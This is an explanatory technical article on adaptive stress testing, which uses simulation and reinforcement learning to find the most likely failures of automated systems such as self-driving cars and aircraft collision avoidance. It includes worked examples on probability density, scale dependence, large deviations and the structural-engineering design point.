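# Finding the most likely way a decision system fails in simulation

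## Why failures are searched for in simulation

Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to search for the most likely sequence of events that leads to an automated decision system failing. The system may be a program that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, a driving policy (the part of a self-driving car that turns sensor readings into steering and braking), or any other system that acts repeatedly in an environment it does not control. Engineers use the method late in development, when failures have become rare but can still kill people. It is part of the wider field of safety validation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines safety validation as investigating whether a system satisfies a stated safety property in the environment where it will operate.

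The method began in aviation. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) to look for near mid-air collisions involving a prototype collision avoidance system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed the general theory in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018; journal version 2020). The survey by Corso and colleagues (journal version 2021) sorts related methods by the question each is used to answer.

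### A car and a crosswalk

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) extended the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. They deliberately chose nearly the simplest scene that contains all the parts of the problem. A car with a desired speed of 25 miles per hour drives towards a crosswalk on an otherwise empty two-lane road, and a pedestrian beside the road starts to cross. The driving program is based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. Koren and colleagues modified it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car stops at the crosswalk.

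The driving program is the *system under test*. The *environment* is what the program has to handle, which here is the road, the pedestrian and the errors in the program's sensor readings. At each time step the simulator needs six numbers, called *disturbances*, that nothing in the scene determines. Two give the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position and velocity. In another simulator, disturbances might set the wind or the manoeuvres of other drivers.

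The *disturbance model* is the probability distribution that describes how likely each disturbance is. Engineers can write it down from expert knowledge or learn it from data. Koren and colleagues used a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, so on average the pedestrian holds course and the measurement error is zero. Sharp swerves and large measurement errors are possible but unlikely.

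One simulated run, with all its disturbances and the states they lead to, is a *trajectory*. The crosswalk scene needed about 100 time steps in the tree-search experiments of Koren and colleagues, so a trajectory with one pedestrian contains about 600 disturbance values. Once those values are fixed, the driving program and the physics determine everything else. The same values therefore produce the same collision every time, which makes it easier to debug.

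The *failure event* is the condition that counts as failure, here contact between the car and a pedestrian. Choosing it takes judgement. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether the car acted correctly depends on the danger to people nearby and on what the written specification forbids.

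The simulator is a *black box*, meaning that the tester can operate it without knowing how it works inside. In the crosswalk study, the search needed only three controls: one to reset the simulator to its starting state, one to advance it by a step and return that step's probability and whether the failure event has occurred, and one to check whether the run is over. Because it needs so little access, the approach can be used on commercial software that arrives as a compiled program, and on neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, which are generally too large to analyse directly. Formal verification, by contrast, works from a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists in that model. It scales poorly because it has to account for every possible execution, so engineers who apply it to large systems often simplify the model or check only part of it.

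### Why random runs are not enough

The obvious way to test the car is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing disturbances at random from the disturbance model, running the simulator many times and counting the collisions. This works well when failures are common, but less well when the system is good and rarely fails.

Suppose that the car fails in a fraction *p* of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing *n* runs without a single failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on *p* after *n* clean runs, set this chance equal to 0.05 and solve. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the answer for small *p* is

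*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero in a series of more than 30 patients. It applies equally to simulated cars. Three thousand runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and more if even one run fails.

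The same reasoning shows that testing on real roads would take an impractical number of miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, compares self-driving cars with the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating their actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

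Testing in simulation removes the danger and much of the waiting, but it still takes many runs. Three million runs of the crosswalk scene, at 100 steps each, take 300 million simulator steps. Those runs cover only one stretch of road with one pedestrian, and each new version of the driving program needs a new set.

Arguably a worse problem than the number of runs required is that three million clean runs give only an upper bound on the failure rate. The engineer still doesn't know what a collision would look like or what to repair. If the true rate is one in a million, a tester who makes a million runs has about a 37% chance of never seeing a failure. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) calls this difficulty the "curse of rarity". When the events that matter are rare, most of the data carry little information about them, and the amount of data needed often grows dramatically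 as the events become rarer. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) adds that this difficulty compounds with that of having very many variables, since a realistic street has far more than six disturbances per step.

Random sampling also wastes runs because it doesn't use the results of earlier ones. Suppose the car stops just short of the pedestrian in one run. A human tester would next try something similar, with the pedestrian a little faster or the sensor error a little larger, but a random sampler draws its next run as if the near miss had never happened. Search methods reduce this waste by scoring each run on how close it came to failure and trying more runs like those that came closest.

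### Three different questions

What a search should look for depends on what the tester wants to know. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks.

*Falsification* tries to show that a system can fail at all by finding any trajectory that ends in the failure event. Many falsification programs look for the most severe failure by minimizing robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the safety property. Robustness is negative when the trajectory violates the property. Falsification does not take into account how probable a trajectory is.

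The second task, *most likely failure analysis*, also looks for a single trajectory, the most probable failure under the disturbance model. Adaptive stress testing performs this task. Lee and colleagues say in their journal article that they are solving "a slightly different problem" from earlier falsification work.

*Failure probability estimation* is the task of estimating how often a system will fail. The result is the total probability of all failing trajectories. For example, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the probability that a measure of safety drops below a threshold under standard traffic conditions. Corso and colleagues consider such estimates important for acceptance and certification, when someone must decide whether a system is safe enough.

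The probability of the most likely failure can be much smaller than the total probability of failure. In an invented example, one particular stumble into the road leads to a collision and has a probability of one in ten million. Ten thousand different patterns of sensor error also each lead to a collision, and each has a probability of one in a billion. The stumble is the most likely failure, but the sensor errors together have a probability of one in a hundred thousand, a hundred times that of the stumble. Fixing only the stumble would remove about 1% of the risk.

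The division into three tasks is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to systems at sea, and notes that simulation testing scales well but never covers every possibility. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) similarly notes that falsification usually covers only a limited portion of the ways a system can fail.

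Unlike random sampling, a directed search that finds no failure does not give the 3/*n* bound, because its runs are not random draws from the disturbance model. A Stanford AI Lab article that covers the same material as the survey in plainer language lists among the open problems how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

### Why probability enters

In many settings, a tester can always find some way to make a system fail. This limits the value of falsification, which seems the more natural place to begin because an engineer would want to know about any possible collision, however unlikely. Lee and colleagues, in the journal article, describe an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment and causes a collision we could not have avoided. A tester who can set the other car's movements freely can produce that crash against any driving program,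 even a perfect one, so the crash is almost no evidence of how good the program is.

Testers can rank such failures by probability. A collision that requires another road user to swerve at the last moment ranks low, because such a large and unusual disturbance is improbable under the disturbance model. A collision that occurs while everyone else behaves more or less normally ranks at the top, and the designer should worry about it.

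The crosswalk study contains a good example. In one version of the scene the pedestrian starts about four metres from the middle of the car's lane, walks across at an ordinary pace and gets hit, with hardly any disturbance at all. The cause was a real flaw. The driving program ignored anybody who had not yet stepped into the road, so it had very little time to react when somebody did, and Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's sensing range beyond the kerb. (They had not set out to build a safe driver, and say so.)

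In another version, the pedestrian starts two metres away, and the search found a collision in which the pedestrian turns towards the car and walks into it. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian and concluded that the result gave the designer nothing to improve. Ranking by probability therefore helps but does not guarantee a useful answer, because the most probable collision in a scene may be one that no driver could prevent. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that in practice the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same types repeatedly. Koren and colleagues proposed narrowing the failure event to collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility.

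### The learner plays the environment

Six hundred disturbance values are far too many to try in every combination. Because the values come in order, a few at each time step, adaptive stress testing can treat the search as a series of decisions.

The standard mathematical description of such a series is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number attached to each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Whatever makes the decisions is called the agent, and the rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Because a simulated run ends after a limited number of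 steps, Lee and colleagues add up the rewards without giving later ones less weight.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of algorithms that search for a good policy by trial and error. The algorithm can work with samples from the transition rule, which a simulator provides, without having the rule written out. It runs an episode, records the rewards, and revises its estimate of the total reward each action is likely to bring in each state. In later episodes it chooses promising actions more often, but still tries others in case the early estimates were wrong. Over many episodes, it increasingly simulates the parts of the problem where the rewards are high.

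In reinforcement learning for driving, the agent is usually the car, which learns to steer and brake in traffic. In adaptive stress testing, the agent controls the car's environment instead. Its actions are the disturbances, so at each step of the crosswalk scene it chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how large the sensor errors are. The driving program stays fixed and is part of the transition rule, which determines what happens next. The agent receives a high reward when the run ends in a collision and is penalized for every improbable disturbance. An agent that does well under this reward has learned to make the car fail using disturbances that are as probable as possible.

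## What "the most likely failure" means

Lee and colleagues state the agent's task as an optimization problem. A run begins in a fixed state *s*₀. At each time step *t* the agent chooses disturbances *x*ₜ in the current state *s*ₜ, and the disturbance model supplies a number *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) that measures how likely they are. If the run ends after *n* steps, and *E* is the set of states that count as failure, the task is to

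maximize *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), subject to *s*ₙ being in *E*.

The sequence of disturbances that solves this problem is the most likely failure. In practice people work with the natural logarithm of the product, the *log-likelihood*, because it is a sum with one term for each step. The same trajectory maximizes both. A difference of 1 in the log-likelihood is a factor of about 2.7 in the product.

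Any trajectory that fails, however improbable, ranks above every trajectory that ends safely. The product only affects the ranking among failures. It doesn't account for severity, so a car that brushes a pedestrian at walking pace counts the same as one that hits him at full speed.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps together assumes that the disturbances at one step depend on those at earlier steps only through the state. A gust of wind that lasts several seconds fits this assumption only if the simulator's state includes the gust.

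In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) assume that the system under test is deterministic, or that testers can make it so, and that all the randomness is in the environment. The system therefore contributes no factor of its own to the formula. Their version does have a factor for the starting state, but it drops out because the start is fixed. "Most likely" therefore means most likely from a given start, and the objective doesn't account for how common that start is on real streets.

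### Ten pushes

A toy example illustrates the definition and can be solved by hand. An object starts at position 0 and receives ten pushes, one per time step. Each push moves the object by an amount drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the final position is the sum of the ten amounts. The run fails if the object ends at 10 or beyond.

The Gaussian density of a single push *x* is e^(−*x*²/2) / √(2π). Multiplying ten of these gives

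*p* = (2π)⁻⁵ × e^(−*Q*/2), where *Q* = *x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*₁₀².

The most likely failure is therefore the sequence with the smallest sum of squares *Q* among those that add up to at least 10. For any ten numbers with mean *m*,

*Q* = 10*m*² + (the sum of the squared deviations from *m*).

The pushes must average at least 1 to cause a failure, so the first term is smallest at *m* = 1. The second term is zero when all the pushes are equal. The most likely failure is therefore ten pushes of exactly 1, with *Q* = 10 and a density of (2π)⁻⁵ × e⁻⁵, or about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷.

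One push of 10 followed by nine of zero also ends in failure, but its sum of squares is 100. Its log-likelihood is 45 units lower than that of ten pushes of one, which makes its density about 3 × 10¹⁹ times smaller. Under a Gaussian model, many small pushes in the same direction are far more likely than one large push. This result depends on the Gaussian. Under a Laplace distribution, where the log-density falls in proportion to the size of the push instead of its square, every way of dividing 10 among pushes that all point forwards is equally likely. Under a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails, the single large push is more likely than the ten small ones.

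### A density is not a probability

The object's final position is Gaussian with variance 10, so its standard deviation is about 3.16, and a position of 10 is about 3.16 standard deviations from the mean. The probability that the object fails by ending at 10 or beyond is about 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, or one run in 1,280.

The density of the most likely failure is more than a thousand times smaller than that. A density becomes a probability only when multiplied by a volume, so this value doesn't mean that the failure happens about once in 1.5 million runs. The chance that ten continuous random pushes all equal exactly 1 is zero. The chance that every push lands within 0.05 of 1 is the density times 0.1¹⁰, about 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, and a narrower margin would give a smaller number.

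The density also depends on the unit of length. Changing the unit from metres to centimetres divides the density of each push by 100 and the density of the whole sequence by 10²⁰. In kilometres, the density of the sequence is about 6.9 × 10²³, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. The chance of failure is 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ in every unit.

A low density isn't a sign that something unusual happened. Ten random pushes have an average sum of squares of 10, the same as the most likely failure, so an ordinary, safe run has the same log-likelihood on average (−14.2). Failures are rare in this example because few sequences push steadily in one direction, not because each of those sequences is less likely than the rest.

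Papers on the method often call a probability density a probability. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, call the quantity they maximize the probability of a trajectory. That is correct when the disturbances come from a finite list, each with its own probability, but most of the published simulators have continuous disturbances, where the quantity is a density. Lipkis and Agogino, of NASA's Ames Research Center, object that the density of a single failure is "not a meaningful quantity in either absolute or relative terms", and warn that readers can easily mistake it for a sign of exceptionally low risk.

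Lipkis and Agogino are right about absolute terms, but their objection seems too strong in relative terms. For two trajectories of the same length in the same units, the ratio of the densities is the ratio of the chances of landing in equally small boxes around each, which is enough to rank them. The ratio leaves out how much room there is for similar failures around each trajectory, which is the reason Lipkis and Agogino give for their objection.

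### Runs of different lengths

Trajectories often differ in length. In Lee and colleagues' formulation, the simulator stops as soon as the failure occurs or after a maximum number of steps, so an early failure has fewer factors in its product than a late one.

How much this matters depends on the scale of the disturbances. When a Gaussian disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, a step with no disturbance adds −0.92 to the log-likelihood, so each such step makes the run less likely. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at the centre is ten times higher, and the same step adds +1.38, making the run more likely.

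Suppose the object in the example fails as soon as it reaches 10, at any time up to the tenth push. The most likely way to get there in *n* steps is with *n* equal pushes of 10/*n*, which have a log-likelihood of −0.92*n* − 50/*n*. For ten pushes this is −14.2. For seven it is −13.6, the highest value for any *n*, so the most likely failure is now seven pushes of about 1.43 each. If we measure distance in a unit ten times as long, the object and the forces on it stay the same, but the standard deviation becomes 0.1 and the threshold becomes 1. The log-likelihood is then 1.38*n* − 50/*n*, which rises with every extra step, so the most likely failure takes all ten pushes.

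The size of a density over seven numbers can't be meaningfully compared with that of a density over ten, because the first is measured per metre to the seventh power and the second per metre to the tenth.

Giving every trajectory the same number of disturbances removes the problem. Lipkis and Agogino do this by treating failure states as absorbing, so a failed run stays failed until a fixed final step. When they sample around a failure that ended early, they fill in the missing steps at random. In the example, the seven-push failure needs three more steps to reach full length. Even if those steps are undisturbed, its log-likelihood falls to −16.3, and the ten equal pushes are more likely in either unit.

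Another remedy is to score each disturbance by its distance from the average disturbance. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer use the Mahalanobis distance in their crosswalk example, which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between variables. An undisturbed step then scores zero, whatever units the disturbances are measured in.

For a Gaussian, the log-density is a constant minus half the *square* of the Mahalanobis distance. Adding up the distances without squaring them gives a different ranking. Ten pushes of 1 and a single push of 10 both have a total distance of 10, but their log-likelihoods differ by 45.

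### A change of scale can reverse the ranking

Switching from metres to feet changes the log-likelihood of every trajectory of a given length by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their order, but a nonlinear change of scale can reorder them.

Suppose the object also fails if it ends at −11 or beyond. The most likely way to end there is ten pushes of −1.1, which have a sum of squares of 12.1. Leaving out the constants, the log-likelihoods are −5 for the failure at +10 and −6.05 for the failure at −11, so the failure at +10 is more likely. The object is also more likely to end at 10 or beyond, with probability 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, than at −11 or beyond, with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

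Now suppose that the programmer records each push *x* as its exponential, *y* = eˣ, which would be a natural choice for a disturbance that multiplies something, such as the gain of a sensor. A push of 1 becomes 2.72, a push of −1.1 becomes 0.33, and no push becomes 1. The density of *y* is the density of *x* divided by *y*, by the standard rule for changing variables, so *x* is subtracted from the log-likelihood of each step. The log-likelihood of the ten pushes of 1 falls by 10 to −15, and that of the ten pushes of −1.1 rises by 11 to +4.95. The failure at −11 is now the most likely failure by about 20 log units, although nothing physical has changed.

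This is because comparing densities means comparing boxes of equal size, and boxes that are equal on one scale are unequal on the other. An interval of length 0.01 on the new scale has a length of about 0.03 on the old scale near a push of −1.1, but about 0.004 near a push of 1. The ratio of these two lengths is roughly 8 for each step, and over ten steps it compounds to more than a billion.

Switching to the exponential scale even changes which run is most likely overall, from one with no pushes to one with ten pushes of −1. Those ten pushes move the object to −10, just short of failure.

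An automated search cannot detect this, because it uses only the density that the simulator returns. Whoever writes the disturbance model chooses the scale, perhaps without realizing that the choice affects the result. A claim to have found the most likely failure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which variables the density is defined over. Disturbances from a finite list avoid the problem, since relabelling an outcome doesn't change its probability.

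### Most probable paths in continuous time

Mathematicians and physicists met the same difficulty in studying random motion in continuous time, where every individual path has probability zero. They solved it by surrounding a smooth curve with a thin tube and computing the probability that the random path stays inside. This probability goes to zero as the tube narrows, but the ratio between the probabilities for tubes around two different curves approaches a limit, which can be used to rank the curves.

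The formula for the ranking is the *Onsager–Machlup functional*. According to *Persistence of Invariant Tori for Stochastic Nonlinear Schrödinger* (2025), Onsager and Machlup introduced it in 1953 for a simple class of random processes with linear drift. (The drift is the velocity that the system would have without noise.) For a system with drift *b* and noise of constant unit strength, the functional assigns to a curve γ the number

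OM[γ] = ∫ ( ½ |γ′ − *b*(γ)|² + ½ div *b*(γ) ) d*t*,

where γ′ is the velocity along the curve and div *b*, the divergence, measures how fast the drift spreads neighbouring points apart. As the tube shrinks, the chance of staying inside it, divided by the chance that pure noise stays in an equally thin tube around zero, approaches e^(−OM[γ]). *Geometric Methods for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026), which derives this limit for drifts that are gradients, cautions that it concerns the neighbourhoods of curves and not the probability of any one path.

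The first term is the continuous version of half the sum of squared pushes. Subtracting the drift from the velocity leaves the part of the motion that the disturbances must produce. With no drift, the most probable path between two points is a straight line, as *Most probable flows for Kunita SDEs* (2022) notes. Ten equal pushes are the discrete-time version of this path.

The second term of the Onsager–Machlup functional has no counterpart in the objective of adaptive stress testing. Where the drift spreads neighbouring paths apart, more of them leave the tube, so the tube is less probable than the disturbances alone would suggest. Because adaptive stress testing ranks sequences of disturbances and the functional ranks paths of the state, they can give different most likely failures for the same system.

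The dependence on scale also remains, because someone has to decide how to measure the width of the tube. *Most Probable KAM Tori in Stochastic Hamiltonian Systems Driven by Multiplicative Noise* (2026) makes this choice explicit by defining a most probable path relative to tubes in a named set of coordinates.

### A typical failure looks different

Even when the length and scale are fixed, the most likely failure may not resemble the failures that occur. The *failure distribution* is the distribution of trajectories given that they fail. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) shows that a failing trajectory's density under this distribution is its ordinary density divided by the probability of failure. The divisor is the same for every trajectory, so the most likely failure is the peak, or *mode*, of the failure distribution.

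In a distribution with many dimensions, samples can be very unlikely to fall near the peak. In the ten-push example, the pushes in any run that ends at exactly 10 average 1, so by the identity above their sum of squares is 10 plus the sum of their squared deviations from that average. For ten independent Gaussian draws, the squared deviations add up to 9 on average (the *n* − 1 in the usual formula for a sample variance). The expected sum of squares is therefore 19, compared with 10 for the most likely path. The log density falls by half the difference, so a typical path that ends at 10 has a log density about 4.5 lower than the most likely path, which makes it about 90 times less dense.

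A typical failing run is also visibly rougher than ten equal pushes. Its pushes vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.95, and about 15% of them point away from the failure. Only about six in ten thousand of these runs have squared deviations from 1 that add up to less than 1. An engineer who watched a thousand of them would, more likely than not, see none that close to ten equal pushes.

The density is highest at the ten equal pushes, but there is very little volume near them. With the final position fixed, the pushes can vary in nine dimensions, so the volume at a distance *r* from this peak grows like *r*⁸. Most of the probability lies at a distance of about 3, where there is much more volume than near the peak and the density is not yet negligible.

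Lipkis and Agogino use the most likely failure as the starting point for a program that samples the failure distribution. They describe it as lying in the region of highest probability mass, but by the calculation above, it is the point of highest density, and most of the mass may be some distance from it. It is still a sensible choice because the program has to start from a valid failure, but the first samples will be smoother than typical failures.

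The gap widens with the number of disturbances. For *n* pushes and a fixed final position, it is (*n* − 1)/2 log units. The crosswalk scene has about 600 disturbance values, so an ordinary random run lies about 300 log units below a run with no disturbances. A failure found by a good search will usually have a far higher log-likelihood than one found by random sampling, but this is not evidence that failures like it happen more often on the road.

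The most likely path can still be informative. In the ten-push example, it is exactly the average of all the paths that end at 10, so it shows what those paths have in common, without their random variation.

A single most likely failure can summarize a simple example with one way to fail, but not one with several. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) illustrate a failure distribution with a single Gaussian step of standard deviation 1 that fails beyond 5 in either direction. The most likely failures, at +5 and −5, are equally likely, so a search that returns only one of them misses half the failures. The average of all the failures is 0, which is the safest position. Delecki and colleagues use cases with several kinds of failure to argue that testers should try to recover the whole distribution of failures.

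### When one path is enough

When the noise is weak enough, the most likely failure does represent the rest. This result comes from *large deviations theory*, the branch of probability that studies how fast the chance of a rare event shrinks as the event becomes more extreme or the noise becomes weaker. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed it for systems that move under small random disturbances. They showed, roughly, that as the noise goes to zero, the single most likely path to failure determines the logarithm of the failure probability, and the runs that fail stay closer and closer to that path.

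*Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) uses a version of this result to design structures. It takes the limit as the failure threshold moves further away while the noise stays the same. The logarithm of the failure probability is then approximately −*I*, where *I* measures how improbable the most likely failure is. In the ten-push example the two limits are equivalent, because halving every push has the same effect as doubling the distance to failure.

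If the pushes have standard deviation σ, the most likely failure has a log-likelihood 5/σ² lower than an undisturbed run. This difference is called the path's *exponent*. The table compares it with the exact probability of failure, and the last column shows what happens if the object can also fail at −11.

| Standard deviation of a push | Exponent of the most likely failure | Probability of ending at 10 or beyond | Minus the log of that probability, divided by the exponent | Share of failures at −11, if both ends count |
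|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.43 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.14 | 1.4% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 5.7 × 10⁻³⁷ | 1.04 | about 1 in 22 million |

As the noise shrinks, the ratio in the fourth column approaches 1, so the single path approximates the logarithm of the failure probability more closely. The failures also become more alike. With a standard deviation of 1, about 15% of the pushes in a run that ends at 10 point the wrong way. This falls to under 2% with 0.5 and about one in 80,000 with 0.25. A typical path to 10 is 4.5 log units less likely than the best path at any noise level, but this gap matters less when the exponent is 80 than when it is 5.

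The last column is perhaps the most useful for a tester. At a standard deviation of 1, a tester who knows only about the failure at +10 misses about a quarter of all failures. At 0.25, the failure at −11 accounts for almost none of them, although its exponent is only about a fifth larger than that of the failure at +10.

The theory concerns the logarithm of the failure probability, so its guarantee is weaker than it may seem. As an estimate of the probability itself, e^(−exponent) is too high by a factor of about 9 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, 16 at 0.5 and 32 at 0.25. The estimate gets worse as the noise shrinks, even though the relative error in its logarithm also shrinks.

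The tester also can't choose how noisy a real sensor is, and the limit doesn't show whether the sensor's errors are small enough for one path to represent all the others. The invented stumble at the crosswalk was the most likely failure but made up only about 1% of the risk. Two failures with exactly the same exponent, like those at +5 and −5, can share the risk at any level of noise.

### The design point

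Structural engineers were looking for the most likely failure long before anyone tested self-driving cars. A bridge or tower fails when the combination of loads and material strengths passes a limit, and the combinations exactly on the limit form the *failure surface*. In 1974 Hasofer and Lind proposed measuring a structure's safety at the point on this surface with the greatest probability density. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) calls this point the most probable failure point, and it is also commonly called the *design point*.

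To find the design point, engineers first convert every uncertain quantity into a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In these coordinates the density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the design point is the point on the failure surface closest to the origin. Its distance from the origin is the *reliability index*, β. In the ten-push example the coordinates are already standard, the design point is ten pushes of 1, and β is the square root of 10, or 3.16.

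An earlier index had a problem similar to the one with scale. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) describes Cornell's index of 1969, which divides the mean of the safety margin by its standard deviation. For the ten pushes, the natural margin is 10 minus the final position. It has mean 10 and standard deviation 3.16, so Cornell's index is also 3.16. The cube of the margin is negative in exactly the same runs, but its index is only 1.15. The structure would seem much less safe just because the margin was written differently. The design point depends only on the failure surface, so cubing the margin doesn't move it. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) gives this invariance as an important reason why engineers adopted the Hasofer–Lind index.

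Standard coordinates also determine which of the failures at +10 and −11 counts as more likely. If someone has recorded the exponential of each push, converting to standard Gaussian variables recovers the original pushes, and +10 is again the more likely failure. Using standard coordinates is a useful convention because it prevents an arbitrary choice of variables from deciding the result.

The same approach works for loads that vary over time. *First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (2026) studies structures that fail if their response to random wind crosses a threshold. It treats a crossing at each instant as a separate failure event with its own design point, and describes all these events with the same set of standard Gaussian variables. Early and late failures therefore have the same number of dimensions, which avoids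 the problem of different lengths.

If we assume a shape for the failure surface, the design point also gives a probability of failure, which the density of a path does not. The *first-order reliability method* replaces the failure surface with a flat one that touches it at the design point. The chance of falling beyond a flat surface at distance β is the chance that a single standard Gaussian variable exceeds β. For the ten pushes, the surface is flat because failure depends only on their sum, so the method gives the exact chance of exceeding 3.16, which is 7.8 × 10⁻⁴.

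When the surface curves, the approximation can miss part of the risk. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) analyzes a parabolic surface with two design points, about 2.91 and 3.09 from the origin. A simulation with 100 million samples estimated the failure probability at 3.02 × 10⁻³, and the first-order method gave 2.82 × 10⁻³ using both design points. The nearer point is the most likely failure, but even when it is located correctly, using it alone would give about 1.8 × 10⁻³, roughly 60% of the simulated value.

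A search may also settle on the wrong point. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* considers a system of two independent parts, one of which fails above 5 standard deviations and the other below −4. The second failure is much more likely and, at about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, makes up nearly all of the failure probability. The paper applies subset simulation, a method that moves samples towards failure in stages, using a function that measures how close each sample is to failing. The method found the right answer with one such function. When the paper used another function that described exactly the same failures, the samples converged on the failure at 5, and the estimated probability was about a hundred times too low.

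## The disturbance model: what may vary, and how likely each variation is

Adaptive stress testing needs a disturbance model. The modeler chooses which variables the search may set, how likely each value is, and how much a value at one step depends on the values before it. Structural engineers similarly need the distribution of every load and material strength before they can find a design point. The failure that ranks first under one disturbance model may rank far down under another, so "most likely" means most likely under the chosen model.

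### What the search may set

For a self-driving car, *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) lists sensor noise, the braking and acceleration of surrounding vehicles, and the movements of pedestrians as possible disturbances. Published studies choose different subsets. The crosswalk search sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial truck while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. Their search sets only the error in the truck's estimate of the nearest vehicle's position, so it can't make the other driver brake or swerve. In their work on aircraft, Lee and colleagues gave the sensors no noise and let the search set the pilots' manoeuvres.

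A variable that the search can't set will never turn up as the cause of a failure. The way a run starts can also hide a cause. For encounters between three aircraft, Lee and colleagues used the Star model, a simple starting arrangement that spaces the aircraft around a circle and points them all at the centre. The search found no failures involving high turn rates, although it had found some with two aircraft, and Lee and colleagues attributed their absence to the Star model. An engineer who didn't know that might have concluded that the collision avoidance system copes well with fast turns.

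### Learning the model from radar

Aviation has the most developed example of a disturbance model learned from records. An *encounter model* is a probability distribution that describes how aircraft move when they come close to one another. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues built one at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration, in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008). They used nine months of data from more than 120 radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. Their software extracted hundreds of thousands of cases in which two aircraft were closer than the standard separation and at significant risk of colliding. It discarded pairs that were close on purpose, such as aircraft in formation or on approach to parallel runways.

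The model consists of two *Bayesian networks*. A Bayesian network has a probability table for each variable, and the probabilities in it can depend on the values of a few other variables. The first network sets up the encounter by drawing the altitude layer, the speeds, the angle of approach and so on. The second gives each aircraft a new turn rate and vertical rate every second, with probabilities that depend on the current rates. The probabilities come from counting how often the radar tracks fell into each range of values. If the model drew turn rate and vertical rate independently, it would produce aircraft that climb steeply while turning tightly, which real aircraft seldom do.

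Kochenderfer and colleagues built the model to generate millions of random encounters, which mainly requires it to be right about ordinary behaviour. A search for the most likely failure relies much more on the rare entries in the tables, where there are few data. Suppose the records contain 300,000 encounters and a certain manoeuvre occurs in none of them. By the 3/*n* rule, its true frequency could still be as high as one in 100,000. The records are also consistent with one in a billion, so the value used in the model has to come from a prior assumption. The difference between these two frequencies is about 9 units of log-likelihood, easily enough to change which failure ranks as most likely.

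Records also limit the situations a model covers. Kochenderfer and colleagues left out encounters below 1,000 feet above the ground. They also warn that applying the model to drones requires special care, because almost all the aircraft in their data had pilots on board. They couldn't remove the effects of TCAS, the collision avoidance system that many of the aircraft carried, because the radar data didn't show which pilots were following its instructions. They expected little bias from this, since American pilots responded to those instructions fairly rarely.

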